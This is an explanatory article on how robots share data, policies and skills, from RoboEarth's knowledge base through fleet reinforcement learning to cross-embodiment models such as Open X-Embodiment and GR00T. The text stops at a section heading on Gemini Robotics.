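# Robots that train other robots and share what they learn

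## What robots can share and what it means for one to teach another

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine acquires an ability from data, rather than having an engineer program each movement. For a long time the data came mostly from a person guiding the robot or from the robot's own attempts, but it can also come from other machines. Robots can pool recordings of what they did, run copies of one control program, or fetch abilities from a shared store, and AI models increasingly write the code that trains robots. People call all of these arrangements "robots teaching robots", though they differ a good deal in how much the machines contribute and how much people still do.

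### How a robot learns a task

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gave real robots the task of packing a phone for sale. A robot arm has to put a manual, a charging cable, a charger, a case and the phone into their places in a box and close the lid, which takes two to three minutes.

The program that controls the arm, now usually a neural network, is called its policy. It takes in what the robot senses at a given moment and outputs the robot's next movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026) writes this as a = π(o, l), where o is the camera image, l is an instruction such as "pack the phone", a is the resulting action and π is the policy. Many policies output a short sequence of future actions at once. A large network may run only a few times a second while the motors need tens of commands a second, so the sequence gives the motors commands to follow between runs.

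A demonstration is a recorded example of a task done correctly. Usually a person controls a robot arm remotely (teleoperation) while a computer logs the images, joint angles and commands. An episode is any one attempt at the task from start to finish, successful or not.

Imitation learning turns demonstrations into a policy. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a computer adjusts the network until its outputs differ as little as possible from the demonstrator's actions in the same situations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that this method is weak because small errors build up. If the gripper drifts a few millimetres to the left while carrying the phone, no demonstration covers its new position, so the next action is a little worse, and the one after that worse again. A common remedy is to let the robot run, have an expert supply the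 right action for each situation it reached, and retrain on the original and new data together. This works, but it requires the expert to remain available.

Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. The robot tries things, and a number called the reward measures how well each attempt went. Training then shifts the policy towards actions that lead to a higher total reward over time. For the phone, the reward could be 1 if everything is in place and the lid is shut, and 0 otherwise. At 30 recorded steps a second, an attempt of two and a half minutes has 4,500 steps and a single 1 or 0 at the end, so it's hard to work out which steps made it succeed or fail. Rewards are also easy to get wrong. If the reward depended only on the lid being shut, the robot would get a 1 for closing an empty box.

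Both methods can use a simulation, a computer model of the arm, the table and the objects. Simulated attempts are cheap, break nothing, and can restart instantly. But the model gets some physical details slightly wrong, such as how cables bend and cardboard sticks. This mismatch is called the reality gap, and according to *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), such discrepancies degrade a policy when it moves to a real robot.

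A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a model that already links pictures and text from the web, then train it further on robot data, so the arm doesn't need packing data to connect the word "charger" with the right object. According to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes from its definition systems in which the large model only picks from a list of ready-made skills. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, introduced in October and November 2026, are general AI models that take a rival approach. They control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code.

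### Four kinds of shared content

Suppose one arm can pack the phone and a second arm can't. They could share four kinds of content, and each requires something different of the second arm.

Facts and maps are the oldest kind of knowledge that robots share. Examples include "the charger goes in the left compartment," the dimensions of the box, and a plan of the packing room. The robot receiving them needs the same vocabulary and coordinate system as the sender, or a way to translate. It also needs the ability to act on what it receives, because knowing where the charger goes doesn't enable a robot to put it there.

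Recorded episodes contain much more detail, including what the cameras and joint sensors registered and what the arm did at each step. They affect a robot's behavior only after somebody trains a policy on them. They are also large. A single phone-packing episode in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, with three camera views, takes up 1.58 gigabytes.

Network weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A second robot can use them as they are if it has the same network design, supplies camera images in the same arrangement and accepts commands in the same format. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, needs 15 gigabytes, according to Kadam and Parsa. Its developers trained it on about 970,000 episodes, but its weights take less space than ten of those phone-packing recordings. The weights' small size makes it practical for robots to send episodes to a central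 computer and get weights back.

The receiving robot also needs hardware that can run the weights. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, every VLA whose developers named the hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre graphics processor or on cloud machines. The robot's own small computer was used only for a smaller share of the computation in a split system. So a robot that "has" a policy often just has a network connection to a server that runs it. One set of weights on that server can control many robots. If the weights are also updated using experience from all of those robots, they are a shared policy, and the robots that send experience and receive updates form a fleet.

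Programs and written guidance are the fourth kind. A program might call one function that finds the phone in the image, another that moves the gripper above it, and a third that closes the fingers. To run it, the second robot needs working versions of the same functions. To use written guidance, such as a note to insert the cable before the charger, it needs an AI model that can turn text into action. People can inspect both programs and guidance. *RESET* (2026), a system that improves robot code inside a simulation, produces skills as readable programs that robots with different bodies can reuse.

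| What passes between robots | What the receiving robot must have | Typical size | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and maps | Common names and coordinates, and a way to act on them | Under a kilobyte for a written fact; far more for a detailed map | Mostly |
| Recorded episodes | A training process, and a similar body and cameras or a method of conversion | 1.58 GB for one phone-packing episode | A person can watch the video |
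| Network weights | The same network design, matching inputs and commands, and a strong processor on board or online | 15 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters | No |
| Programs and written guidance | The functions that the program calls, or a model that can follow text | Usually kilobytes | Yes |

The last column matters most when something goes wrong. An engineer who finds the line "close gripper with 40 newtons" can see why the phone's screen cracked. A neural network's weights are several billion numbers that an engineer can't read this way, so the practical way to find out what they will do is to run the network and watch. Even readable code can look correct and still fail, because the function that locates the phone is itself a neural network.

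As robotics companies and researchers tend to use the word, a skill may be a recorded motion, a set of weights, a program or a page of guidance. A skill library is a shared store where robots or AI models retrieve skills and add new ones. Because skills take such different forms, two libraries of the same name and size can hold very different things.

### Why the same body makes it easy

Copying a policy's weights to an identical robot arm is a file transfer. The second arm has the same joints, cameras and gripper, so the policy's outputs produce the same movements as on the first. The second arm needs no training, and neither does any later copy.

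*Learning from Fleet Experience* points out that robots of the same model are not quite identical, because their hardware and calibration vary. A camera may sit a degree off, or one joint may have more play than another. Careful researchers therefore test a policy on a held-out robot, one that supplied none of the training data.

A different body, or embodiment, is another matter. Some policies put out a target angle for every joint. Imagine a simple arm with two links of 30 centimetres each, the first raised 60 degrees from the table and the second bent back by 60 degrees so that it lies level. The gripper's distance from the base is then

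x = 30·cos 60° + 30·cos 0° = 45 cm,

and its height is 30·sin 60°, or about 26 cm. Send the same two angles to an arm with 35-centimetre links and the gripper ends up at 52.5 cm and about 30 cm. It misses by nearly 9 centimetres, in a job where a few millimetres decide whether the phone drops into its slot. An arm with a third joint would find no number for it in the message at all.

Engineers can avoid part of this by having the policy output the gripper's position and tilt and letting each robot's controller calculate the joint angles. That removes the error in the example. It doesn't help if the target is beyond the second arm's reach, or if the second arm has a suction cup where the first had two fingers, because a suction cup can't pinch a cable. A policy trained on images from a wrist camera also gets an unfamiliar picture from a ceiling camera, even when the phone hasn't moved. Arms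 differ in weight, speed and grip strength too, and these differences matter most during contact, when the charger has to push past the cardboard edge.

Cross-embodiment transfer means applying what was learned on one kind of robot body to another kind. Data from another robot can also make a robot perform worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Content generally transfers less well the closer it is to motor commands. For example, any robot can use the fact that the charger goes on the left, but a list of joint angles works for only one design.

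### Three jobs for a machine teacher

Copying one robot arm's weights to another shares what the first has learned, but it isn't teaching in the usual sense. A machine teacher helps create or improve a policy, and it can do so in three ways.

One robot can teach another by supplying examples. Gammelli and colleagues note that the expert in imitation learning is typically a person but can also be an existing control policy. For example, an arm that already packs phones can record its successful runs for a new network to imitate. If that arm first learned from 50 human demonstrations, the technique in its recordings still came from people. A simulation or a video-generating model can also produce examples. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* uses the term "data engine" for a system that, unlike a fixed dataset, keeps generating or transforming training data.

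One robot can teach another by judging its attempts. If the task is packing a phone and its accessories, a program might examine the final camera image and mark the episode as a success if all five items are in place and the lid is shut. This mark, called a success label, can determine which episodes the next round of training will imitate, or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The judge never has to pack a phone itself, but its mistakes carry over into training. If it accepts boxes with a missing cable, training will reinforce leaving out the cable.

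Coding agents do the remaining job, which is to write the instructions or the training code. These agents are AI models that write, run and correct programs by themselves over many steps. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write the success test, write the routine that puts the objects back, and alter the code that trains the policy. The agents also exchange successful versions through Git, a standard tool for tracking and merging changes to code. Such an agent may run on a server and have no body, so "robot" is a loose term for it, even when it does teach robots.

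A system may combine these jobs or use a machine for only one of them. For instance, a fleet's robots may generate all the examples while people judge every one.

### What people may still do

Five human jobs turn up again and again around these systems, and they grow at very different rates.

The most visible work is giving the first demonstrations, since someone has to show the task before there is a policy worth improving. Kadam and Parsa list several methods that adapt to a new task with about 50 demonstrations. Each new task requires this work, but the amount hardly depends on how many robots later run the policy.

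Success labels and resets are simpler but can add up to more work. A reset puts the robot and the objects back for another attempt, which here means emptying the box and laying out the five items again. Every episode needs a reset, so if people do them, doubling the number of robots roughly doubles the work. The same goes for labels, although pressing a button for success or failure takes far less time and skill than steering an arm. Automating these jobs moves the human effort to an earlier stage. In *ENPIRE*, people give feedback while the agents build the success test and the reset routine from a few minutes of recorded successes and failures.

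Safety limits restrict where the arm may go and how it may move, regardless of the policy's output. Xiao and colleagues treat a breach as an immediate failure of the attempt, followed by a reset. Software can enforce such a limit thousands of times a day, but a person has to decide how close the gripper may come to someone's hand. Often someone also watches and repairs the robots.

Approval is the decision to let a new policy, program or skill run on working robots. It can require a test on held-out robots and a signature for each update. A company may instead set its fleet to load every new version automatically, so that the only human approval is the initial decision to turn that setting on.

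## 2009 to 2019: from written knowledge bases to pooled experience

In December 2009, five European universities and the electronics company Philips started RoboEarth, a project to build an internet for robots. The EU gave it about 4 million euros, according to a talk by Mohanarajah (2013), who worked on it at ETH Zurich. They planned to write knowledge down in a form any robot could use. Ten years later, most of the effort in the field had shifted to pooling recordings of what robots had tried.

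### The hope of a web for robots

Most robots at the time performed a single task. In *A World Wide Web for Robots*, Waibel, Beetz and colleagues (2011) counted about 8 million service robots, most of them toys or machines that cleaned floors and mowed lawns in fixed patterns. Another million were industrial robots, which mostly repeated preprogrammed motions. Thousands of robotic systems kept solving the same basic problems, and almost none could use another system's solution.

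The main example is a hospital room. Robot A serves a patient a drink, logs where it found the bottle and the bed, gets help from a person when it is stuck, and uploads what it learned. Later robot B, which has never done the task, downloads this and looks for the bottle first on the cupboard, where robot A found it. The bottle may have moved and robot B may have different wheels, so robot B uses the download as a starting point and corrects it with its own sensors.

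Some robots already shared knowledge in this way. Waibel and colleagues mention Kiva Systems, whose 1,000 warehouse robots used a common model of their surroundings. Those robots belonged to one company and worked in buildings arranged for them, while RoboEarth was for robots of any make in unprepared rooms. Van de Molengraft, Beetz and Fukuda (2011), who edited a journal issue on the subject, argued that household work needs an enormous amount of knowledge and that almost every robot could already connect to the web.

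James Kuffner, a roboticist at Google, named the wider idea "cloud robotics" in 2010. The term covers both shared data stores, which RoboEarth began with, and remote computing for robots. The stores can hold images, maps, object descriptions and control policies.

### What RoboEarth held

| Entry | Contents | Example from the drink-serving task |
|---|---|---|
| Object model | Pictures or 3D data for recognising the object, its size, and how its parts move | A cabinet, with the positions of its door hinges |
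| Environment map | A map file for navigation, plus a list of objects with their positions and the time a robot last saw them | A hospital room, filed by city, street, building, floor and room number |
| Action recipe | The steps of a task, their order, and what a robot needs for each | Drive to the bottle, grasp it, drive to the bed, hold it out, open the gripper |

Recipes could contain other recipes. "Grasp the bottle", for instance, was a recipe of six smaller steps, such as opening the gripper and reaching for the object.

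A robot can use such an entry only if it can work out what the words mean. RoboEarth therefore used an ontology, a hierarchy of categories with rules that a program can reason over. The ontology came from KnowRob, a knowledge system for robots that Moritz Tenorth and Michael Beetz had developed in Munich. Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues report in *Representation and Exchange of Knowledge About Actions, Objects, and Environments* that KnowRob had about 130 categories of action. Because of the hierarchy, somebody had to record only once that every kind of reaching needs a movable arm, and every recipe with a reaching step inherited that requirement.

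### From a request to a movement

Suppose a robot receives the command "serve a drink". It searches the database for a recipe with that label and sends along a description of itself, listing its sensors, joints and software. KnowRob then checks whether the robot can carry out the recipe. The rule is simple. If Req(A) is everything that task A and all its steps depend on, and Av(R) is everything that robot R has, then

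missing(A, R) = Req(A) \ Av(R),

which means the items in the first set that are absent from the second. The task is feasible when nothing is missing. If something is, the robot looks for it in the database, since a recognition model for a bottle can be downloaded while an arm can't.

The hierarchy lets KnowRob match a requirement even when the database has no entry of exactly that type. If a recipe requires an "environment map", for example, KnowRob can infer that a map from a flat laser scanner and one from a 3D scanner both qualify, and it picks the one that this robot has the software to read. For a PR2, a two-armed research robot whose description listed 158 components, finding and matching the drink recipe took 1.41 seconds, and downloading it took another one to two. Tenorth and colleagues say that a match shows only that no listed part is missing, not that the robot will succeed.

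A recipe is still too abstract to control a robot's motors. *RoboEarth Semantic Mapping*, by Riazuelo, Tenorth and colleagues, describes how the system turns it into code. For each step, the system looks for a small code-writing program that suits the robot, and a human operator chooses if several fit equally well. The program fills in details from the robot's description, such as the height of its camera. In simulation, one recipe for finding an object produced four different plans, one for each combination of two robots and two sets of rooms.

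Tenorth and colleagues tested the whole process on a PR2 and on Amigo, a care robot from Eindhoven, in two mock hospital rooms with different layouts but the same type of cabinet. The first robot had no information about how the cabinet door moved. It pulled the door open, estimated the hinge's position from its arm's movement, and uploaded the result. The second robot could not have located the hinge itself because it lacked an arm that gives way under resistance, but it opened the door using the downloaded estimate.

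So one machine did supply another with something it needed, but people supplied nearly everything else, including the recipe, the ontology and the code for grasping and driving.

An earlier test left more of the learning to the robots. Waibel and colleagues put two types of football robot in a maze of 48 squares. Each robot could move one metre in four directions, and the robots shared a table with a number for every square and move, 192 in all. They used Q-learning, in which Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward for making move a in square s. After each move the robot nudges that number towards

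r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward (here a small cost for moving), s′ is the square it has reached, the maximum runs over the moves a′ available there, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Each robot downloaded the table, crossed the maze, and uploaded an improved version. In the end all of them took the shortest path. Nobody had written that path down, and the same equation came back seven years later in a much larger experiment.

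### What the cloud computed

At first, RoboEarth could only store information. Rapyuta, a later addition, also let a robot start a program on a remote server and exchange data with it, according to Robohub's *Rapyuta, the RoboEarth Cloud Engine*.

Map-making shows why this helped. A moving robot has to track its position many times a second while also correcting the whole map, which gets slower as the map grows. Riazuelo and colleagues left the tracking on the robot and moved the corrections to the cloud. Tracking then took about 10 milliseconds per camera image regardless of map size. With everything on board, the time rose past 33 milliseconds, too slow to keep up with the camera. In *Cloud-based Collaborative 3D Mapping in Real-Time with Low-Cost Robots*, Mohanarajah, Usenko and colleagues used Rapyuta to merge the maps of several robots whose processors were no better than a smartphone's.

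The shared knowledge also cut down searching. A robot looking for a bottle could use a public database of common-sense statements about where things are kept. The system estimated the chance of finding object O at location L as

P(O | L) = count(O, L) / count(L),

so if 50 statements mentioned cabinets and 10 of those put a bottle there, the estimate was 0.2. It then used Bayes' rule to turn this into the likeliest location for a bottle. In a simulated hospital room, a robot had to look from at most 9 positions, against 40 for an exhaustive search. In a two-room suite the number fell from 100 to 15. These are worst-case counts, and they depend on the bottle being somewhere sensible.

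### A drink on the floor

RoboEarth gave its final demonstration in Eindhoven in January 2014, with four robots in a mock hospital. According to New Atlas, two robots of different models mapped two rooms using the same stored instructions. A third took a patient's request for a drink and looked up how to handle it. The fourth, which had never been in the room, used the others' maps to deliver the drink.

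The drink ended up on the floor, according to *Cooperating researchers make robots learn from each other*, an article in Cursor for the university's own readers. The researchers still counted the day a success because they were testing whether knowledge passed between the machines, and it did. That seems fair for the maps, though the spill shows that a good map does little to help a robot hold a cup. René van de Molengraft, who led the project, called the system a prototype and said a product could easily be ten years away.

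The computer scientist Ashutosh Saxena and colleagues launched RoboBrain in 2014 to reduce how much knowledge people had to write for robots. It gathered material from websites, robot trials and existing databases into a graph of about 45,000 concepts and 98,000 relations between them, for example that a mug has a handle and that a hand can grasp it there. In *One Brain to Teach Them All*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Saxena gives the example of a person using an espresso machine. He said RoboBrain should keep the order of the steps and the parts the person touches but leave out the video, which he considered "just data" rather than knowledge.

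A PR2 at Cornell University learned to pick up different cups and passed on where to hold them and which way up to put them down. A Baxter, a two-armed robot with different joints and grippers, then used this information at Brown University to place cups on small stands. RoboBrain could mark the handle in Baxter's picture, but it had no model of Baxter's body, so Baxter's own software had to work out how to move the arm.

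### Why written knowledge stayed small

Neither project became the web its founders had hoped for. Nobody measured the causes, but the researchers' own lists of unsolved problems suggest likely reasons.

One problem was the amount of work involved. Serving one drink required a recipe, a map, recognition models for the bottle, the bed and the cabinet, a parts list for each robot, and programs that generated code for the steps. A graphical editor made recipes easier to write, and robots could add maps and object positions themselves, but people still had to define the categories and keep the database in order. Tenorth and colleagues wondered whether the database would need human moderators, and how a robot should choose among hundreds of models of cups.

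A deeper problem was that every recipe broke down into steps such as "close the gripper", and the robot needed working code for each of them before it could begin. Tenorth and colleagues acknowledged that their language couldn't describe forces or accelerations, so it couldn't be used to teach a new kind of movement to a robot that lacked the code.

RoboEarth also had to work on robots with different bodies, so it used a layer of standard commands such as "move to" and "grasp", which each robot's engineers had to implement for their own hardware. CORDIS's *A new world wide web strictly for robots*, an interview with the project, presents this division as the answer to the hardware problem. The design was sound, but it shifted work to the robot makers, who had little reason to do it while the database was small. In 2011, Waibel and colleagues had doubted whether the benefits would be enough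 of an incentive. When the EU grant ended, there were no real plans for a second RoboEarth.

Tenorth and colleagues defended RoboEarth as a complement to a robot's normal software, so a failed search left the robot no worse off than before. They also found recipes easier to change and move between robots than compiled programs, for example when they set up robots to advise customers in a convenience store. In *Teach One, Teach All*, Scheutz argued that written knowledge could spread faster than anything learned from large datasets, because a person could explain a new action to one robot in ordinary language and every connected robot could have it at once. Scheutz demonstrated this with two robots. The robots must use the same data formats and already be able to perform the parts of the action. These requirements also held RoboEarth back.

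Parts of the approach are still in use. Researchers at the University of Bremen continued to develop KnowRob and published a second version in 2018. Mohanarajah later co-founded Rapyuta Robotics, which makes warehouse robots. Shared knowledge that people can read returned in 2026, when AI agents began to write it.

### Getting robots to fill the store

Stefanie Tellex and John Oberlin at Brown University started the Million Object Challenge to have robots make their own entries, which might spare people the work of writing them. For example, a Baxter robot moved its arm over a hairbrush and photographed it from many positions while an infrared sensor measured depth. It then tried different grips, lifted the brush and shook it. If the brush stayed in place, the robot saved its model of the brush and the grip for others to download. Research laboratories had about 300 Baxters, so the same file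 could be useful in many places.

MIT Technology Review reported in *Robots That Teach Each Other* (2016) that the Brown team had data on roughly 200 objects. That was 0.02% of its target of one million. The robots had taken over most of the recording, but each entry covered one particular object, so even a million entries would leave out most of the objects in the world.

Dex-Net, from Ken Goldberg's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, built its dataset by computation, without physical trials. The first version, from 2016, held more than 10,000 digital object shapes and 2.5 million possible grasps for a gripper with two parallel fingers. For each grasp, a computer slightly varied the object's position and the friction and calculated how often the grip would hold. Jeffrey Mahler and colleagues used a similar method in *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) to generate 6.7 million synthetic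 examples, each with a depth image, a grasp and a score for the grasp's robustness. They trained a neural network to predict the score directly from the image.

A robot no longer had to find its object in the store, because the network could score grasps on shapes that the store had never contained. On a real two-armed robot, the network succeeded in 93% of attempts with eight awkwardly shaped objects from its training. In a test with 40 household objects that were new to it, 68 of the 69 grasps it rated as robust worked. The physics came from formulas that people had written, and the results apply to lifting single objects with one type of gripper.

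Claudia Pérez-D'Arpino and Julie Shah at MIT worked on sharing skills between robots with different bodies. In their system C-LEARN (2017), a person first taught the robot a small knowledge base about reaching for and grasping basic shapes, then demonstrated a longer task once in a 3D computer interface. C-LEARN stored the key positions and the geometric rules that connected them, such as keeping the gripper parallel to a cylinder's axis, but no joint angles.

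The first robot was Optimus, a two-armed machine that learned tasks such as opening a door and taking an object out of a container. The researchers then gave the same rules to Atlas, a humanoid about six feet tall, and a motion planner calculated new joint angles for Atlas that satisfied them. A person had taught the task, and Atlas performed it only in simulation, though news reports described this as one robot teaching another. It was still an early case of transferring a whole skill between two very different bodies. It worked because the task depended on geometry, whereas a rule about parallel axes can't describe how a cable bends.

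### Google's shared bin-picking experiment

In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google tried a much cruder approach, described in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*. They set up between 6 and 14 robot arms, each in front of a bin of household objects, and had them try to pick the objects up. The arms made about 800,000 attempts over two months. The researchers wrote no object models and gave no demonstrations.

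At first the arms moved at random. After each attempt, a program checked whether the fingers had stopped before closing fully, and compared pictures of the bin before and after the arm dropped whatever it held. The program used these checks to label each attempt as a success or failure, so no person had to. Dropping the object back into the bin also reset the arm's task for the next attempt. People replaced the objects from time to time and kept the arms running.

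All the episodes went to one neural network, which learned to estimate

g(I, v) = the probability that a grasp will succeed,

where I is the current camera image and v is a proposed movement of the gripper. If an attempt had ten steps, the computer could make ten training examples from it, each pairing the image at that step with the remaining movement to the final position and the final success or failure. When picking something up, the robot scored many random movements, concentrated on the best ones, tried variations of those, and carried out the winner. It then took a new picture and started again. That let it follow an object that rolled away.

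The finished system failed in about 18% of its first 30 grasps on objects it hadn't seen before. A version that chose its grasp once and didn't correct it failed in 34%, but that difference comes from watching while moving, so it doesn't measure the effect of sharing. In a separate comparison of networks trained on different amounts of data, those trained on roughly the first eighth failed almost half the time. Later attempts also came from better policies, so part of the improvement with more data may be due to its quality.

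The extra arms clearly saved time, since the work took about 3,000 robot-hours, or 125 days without a break for a single arm. The arms also differed slightly in camera position and finger wear, so the network couldn't rely on the quirks of one machine. In a second experiment, eight robots of another type made over 900,000 attempts, and the researchers found that combining data from the two types could improve grasping.

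### Sharing practice on doors

Grasping suited this method because each attempt took seconds and clearly succeeded or failed. Opening a door is harder because the robot has to reach the handle, turn it and then pull, and random movements will almost never do all of that.

Shixiang Gu and colleagues at Google and elsewhere used reinforcement learning for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016). They gave partial rewards for approaching the handle and for turning it, and measured the movement with a sensor on the door. Two arms each practised on a door and sent every step to a shared memory. A separate computer used this memory to keep training one policy, and both arms regularly fetched the newest version. Neither arm had to wait for the other, so a slow attempt on one didn't hold up training.

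The two arms together reached a 100% success rate after about two and a half hours and fewer than 500,000 updates to the network. One arm practising alone learned much more slowly. The experiment was small, but it directly compared shared and solitary practice, so it is better evidence for the value of sharing than the much larger grasping study.

Ali Yahya and colleagues extended the idea to four robots and camera images in *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person first guided each robot's arm through the motion of opening a door. Each robot then refined the movement on a slightly different door, while a central network learned to reproduce what all four were doing. The shared policy took less time to train than a single robot's and, because it had learned from several doors, coped better with variation between them.

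### QT-Opt and the 96% grasp

Google's largest experiment of the period, *QT-Opt* (2018), again had robot arms grasp objects from a bin. Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues used seven arms, which made about 580,000 grasp attempts in 800 robot-hours over four months. A hand-written program that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time made the first attempts, and the learned policy took over when it became better. People changed the objects every few hours on working days, and the arms ran unattended at night and at weekends.

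QT-Opt used the same learning rule as RoboEarth's maze robots. Those robots had shared a table of 192 numbers, one for each combination of square and move. There are far too many possible camera images for a table, so QT-Opt used a neural network with about 1.2 million parameters to estimate Q for any image and movement. It also had no fixed list of moves to compare, so the computer searched for the maximum in the equation by sampling possible movements and narrowing in on the best. The robot received a reward of 1 if it was holding an object at the end of the attempt, with a small penalty for each step.

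Because this rule scores an action by what it makes possible later, the policy learned behaviors that nobody had programmed. The robot pushed blocks apart to make room for its fingers and tried again when an object slipped. The 2016 method scored each movement by whether it led straight to a successful grasp, so it could not assign value to a push that picked up nothing.

Trained only on the stored attempts, the policy succeeded in 87% of grasps on objects it had never encountered. After another 28,000 practice attempts, during which training continued, it succeeded in 96% of about 700 test grasps. Google's earlier method had managed 78% on the same test. Most of the improvement over that method probably came from the new algorithm, and the study had no single-arm version for comparison. But the rise from 87% to 96% came from less than 5% more data, which suggests that fresh attempts by the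 current policy, which a group of working robots produces all the time, are much more useful than old ones.

By 2019, the store in a project like this held camera images, the movements that followed, and a record of whether they succeeded. This was the "just data" that Saxena had wanted to leave out. Unlike RoboEarth's store, it had no entry for a cup or a handle, and no step called "grasp". People no longer had to describe objects and tasks by hand, and there was no gap between a written step and a movement, because the network output the movement itself. But people could not correct the network's behavior the way they could correct a line in a recipe, because that behavior depended on a million parameters. QT-Opt's seven arms were also all of the same type and did a single task. It was uncertain how useful their 580,000 attempts would be for another kind of arm until researchers began to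 build datasets from many types of robot.

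## 2019 to 2026: sharing skills between robots with different bodies

QT-Opt's seven arms could share every recording because they were all of the same type. Laboratories own many different arms, though, and joint angles that suit one arm make another miss its target. Cameras cause similar errors. In a simple camera, an object appears

u = f · X / Z

pixels from the centre of the picture, where X is its distance to the side, Z is its distance from the camera, and f depends on the lens. If f is 600, a cup 10 centimetres to the left appears 120 pixels from the centre for a camera half a metre away, but only 60 pixels for a camera a metre away. A policy that learned with the near camera would take 60 pixels to mean 5 centimetres, and the arm would reach half as far as it should.

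Researchers first tried pooling recordings from many kinds of robots, hoping a network would learn to handle the differences between them by itself. Later they built networks with separate parts for each body. In 2026 two groups avoided much of the problem by passing on a task's goal or its geometry and letting each robot work out its own movement.

### Pooling recordings from many laboratories

*RoboNet* (2019) tested whether recordings from some robots could help a different one. Its database held about 162,000 episodes, or 15 million video frames, from seven types of robot. The robots collected nearly all of the data themselves by moving mostly at random among objects while cameras recorded, so nobody had to demonstrate a task.

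The researchers trained two kinds of network on it. One used the current picture and a proposed movement to predict the video that would follow. A robot could compare the predicted videos for many movements and carry out the movement whose video ended closest to a picture of the goal. The other network used pictures from before and after a movement to infer what the movement was.

For the main test, the researchers trained a network on recordings from all the robots except one type of arm, either a Franka or a Kuka, and then continued training it on a small number of recordings from that arm. It did better than a network trained only on that arm's recordings, even though the second network had 4 to 20 times as many of them. Training on the other robots first greatly reduced the number of recordings needed from a new arm, but some were still needed.

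*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) was far larger, with over a million episodes from 22 types of robot. Researchers at 21 institutions contributed, mostly by converting existing datasets into one file format. The data included QT-Opt's grasps and many human demonstrations. The researchers trained two models on parts of this data, RT-1-X with 35 million parameters and RT-2-X with 55 billion.

The benefit of the pooled data depended on how much data a laboratory already had. In laboratories with small datasets, RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often on average than the policies those laboratories had developed for their own robots. RT-1-X did no better than the same network trained only on one robot's data when that robot's dataset was already large. The researchers concluded that the network was too small to absorb such varied data, and the much larger RT-2-X did not have this problem.

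The best evidence that a skill had transferred between bodies came from tasks that appeared in the recordings of the WidowX, a small and cheap arm, but not in those of Google's own robot. Google's robot succeeded in 27% of trials on these tasks with RT-2, which had learned from no other robot, and in 76% with RT-2-X. When the researchers retrained RT-2-X without the WidowX recordings, the success rate fell to 43%. Google's robot had evidently learned something from the WidowX, though people had steered the WidowX during the recordings.

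Robot datasets like this one are still used, and OpenVLA learned from the same pool. But some of the largest models now get most of their data from video of people. The chipmaker NVIDIA used a few thousand hours of teleoperation to train GR00T N1.6, a VLA for humanoids and other robots. For its successor, GR00T N1.7, the company used 20,854 hours of video from cameras worn by people working in factories, shops, hospitals and homes. NVIDIA reasons that a person, like a humanoid, has two hands and sees the task from the front. Recording people also requires no robot, and they work at normal speed.

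### A common format for actions

Recordings from different bodies are useful together only if "move left" means the same thing in all of them. The RT-X models partly standardized actions by describing each one with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its tilt and one for how far it was open. But the researchers didn't align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same numbers could send two arms in different directions. The network had to infer from the picture which robot it was controlling.

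*EgoScale* (2026), the research behind GR00T N1.7, uses a stricter format. It records how the wrist moves from one video frame to the next, as seen from the wrist itself. If the matrix T(t) describes the wrist's position and tilt at time t, then the action is

ΔT = T(t)⁻¹ · T(t+1).

Suppose someone now bolts the arm to a different corner of the table. Every T becomes B·T, where B describes the shift, and the action becomes

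(B·T(t))⁻¹ · B·T(t+1) = T(t)⁻¹ · B⁻¹ · B · T(t+1) = T(t)⁻¹ · T(t+1).

B cancels out, so the action stays the same. The formula also contains no joint angles or link lengths, so a person's wrist and a robot's wrist can follow the same instruction. Each robot's controller then calculates the joint angles.

*WLA³* (2026) describes several different choices made by other developers. Qwen-RobotManip expresses the gripper's motion relative to the camera, so the picture and the command have the same point of reference. Being-H0.5 divides the action into slots, each with a fixed meaning across robots.

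All of these formats describe where the hand should go, but they don't determine what happens when it touches something. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that even when two robots are supposed to move an object in the same way, the object may slip from a gripper of another shape, or a robot that responds differently to commands may press too lightly.

### Separate layers for each body

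A wrist format also leaves out the fingers, which differ more than arms do. *EgoScale*'s network first learns from human hand movements converted to fit a mechanical hand with 22 joints. The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, has a three-fingered hand with seven joints, and no simple rule turns 22 joint angles into seven.

NVIDIA's solution, which *GR00T N1* (2025) introduced, is to give each body its own small networks at the entrance and exit of a large shared one. GR00T N1 has two main parts. A model that handles pictures and language runs 10 times a second and interprets the scene and the instruction. An action module runs at 120 times a second and produces the movements. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a usable sequence of actions. For a robot r, one round of refinement looks like this:

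z = E_r(s, ã)
h = F(z, o, l)
a = D_r(h)

Here s is the robot's joint readings and ã is the rough draft of the action. E_r is robot r's own encoder, which converts both into a fixed-length list of numbers, z. F is the shared network, which combines z with the camera image o and the instruction l. D_r is the robot's own decoder, which turns the result, h, into commands for that robot's joints. D_r outputs seven numbers for the G1's hand and 22 for the larger hand.

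During training, an episode from the G1 changes F as well as the G1's encoder and decoder. Only the changes to F reach other robots, so everything the robots learn from one another has to be stored in F. In *EgoScale*, the shared part includes the whole picture-and-language model and the main action network, and the separate parts are small.

In this design, a new kind of robot's encoder and decoder don't work until the network has fitted them using recordings of that robot moving. Somebody has to make these recordings, but they needn't show the task that the robot is supposed to take over from others.

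### Motion transfer in Google's Gemini Robotics

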